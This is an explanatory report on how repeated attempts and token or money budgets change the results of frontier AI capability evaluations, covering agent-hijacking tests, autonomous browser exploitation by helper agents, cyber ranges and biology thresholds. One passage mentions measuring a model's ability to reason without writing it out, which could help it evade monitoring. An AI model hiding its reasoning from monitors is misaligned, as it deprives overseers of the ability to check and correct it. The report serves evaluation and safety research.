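Government testers and independent groups also differ in how they allow for repeated attempts. CAISI's hijacking test allowed 25 attempts at each attack, though it measured how easily attackers could misdirect an agent, not what the agent could do for an attacker. METR, an independent evaluation group, is known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute used a similar measure for GPT-6 Astra's ability to do mathematics without writing out its reasoning, which could help a model evade monitoring. Time horizons depend on average success, so they understate what an attacker can achieve by retrying a task and checking the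 results. If attempts are independent, a model that completes a task half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

In tests of hacking by agents, it is unclear what counts as one attempt, because an agent can write an exploit, test it, see it fail and try again within a single run. In OpenAI's test against a widely used browser, GPT-6 Astra had up to 64 helper agents and worked for 29 hours before its first success, against a version that lacked some security features. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public release. A budget in money, time or tokens describes such a test better than the number of attempts, $k$. OpenAI already reports results on another test, ExploitGym, by the number of tokens the model used.

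AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

### Attempts and safety thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and whether a model crosses one can depend on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a framework required extra protection for any model that solves at least 60% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol (27%) nor GPT-6 Astra (59%) would reach that threshold by average success, but both would if the rule counted challenges solved at least once.

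OpenAI's actual threshold for critical hacking ability doesn't specify a number of attempts, a success rate or a budget. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. A model that succeeds once in 100 runs would arguably qualify if a program can start the runs and detect the success. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, partly because of the browser test, while Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets differed, and the amount of effort allowed may have differed too.

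For biology, OpenAI sets numerical warning levels based on how well experts do. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, below the warning level of 54%. Counting the better of two answers would raise the 41.4% to 66% if every question were equally hard for the model, but wouldn't change it if the model always got the same questions right. Crossing the 54% level this way would mean little, because a novice couldn't pick the better answer and the experts presumably gave only one answer each.

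Anthropic released one underlying model both as Fable 5, which has safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, which lacks them and went to a few trusted partners. For the later Mythos 5.1, assessors judged biological ability as a whole. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that they broadly agreed the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps, and that none considered it a world-leading expert. Such a judgment involves no set number of attempts $k$, and none is needed when the concern is help to a novice. But a threshold for hacking needs a stated budget, such as one working exploit for less than $10,000. Otherwise, two testers could run the same model on the same targets and disagree about whether it had met the threshold.
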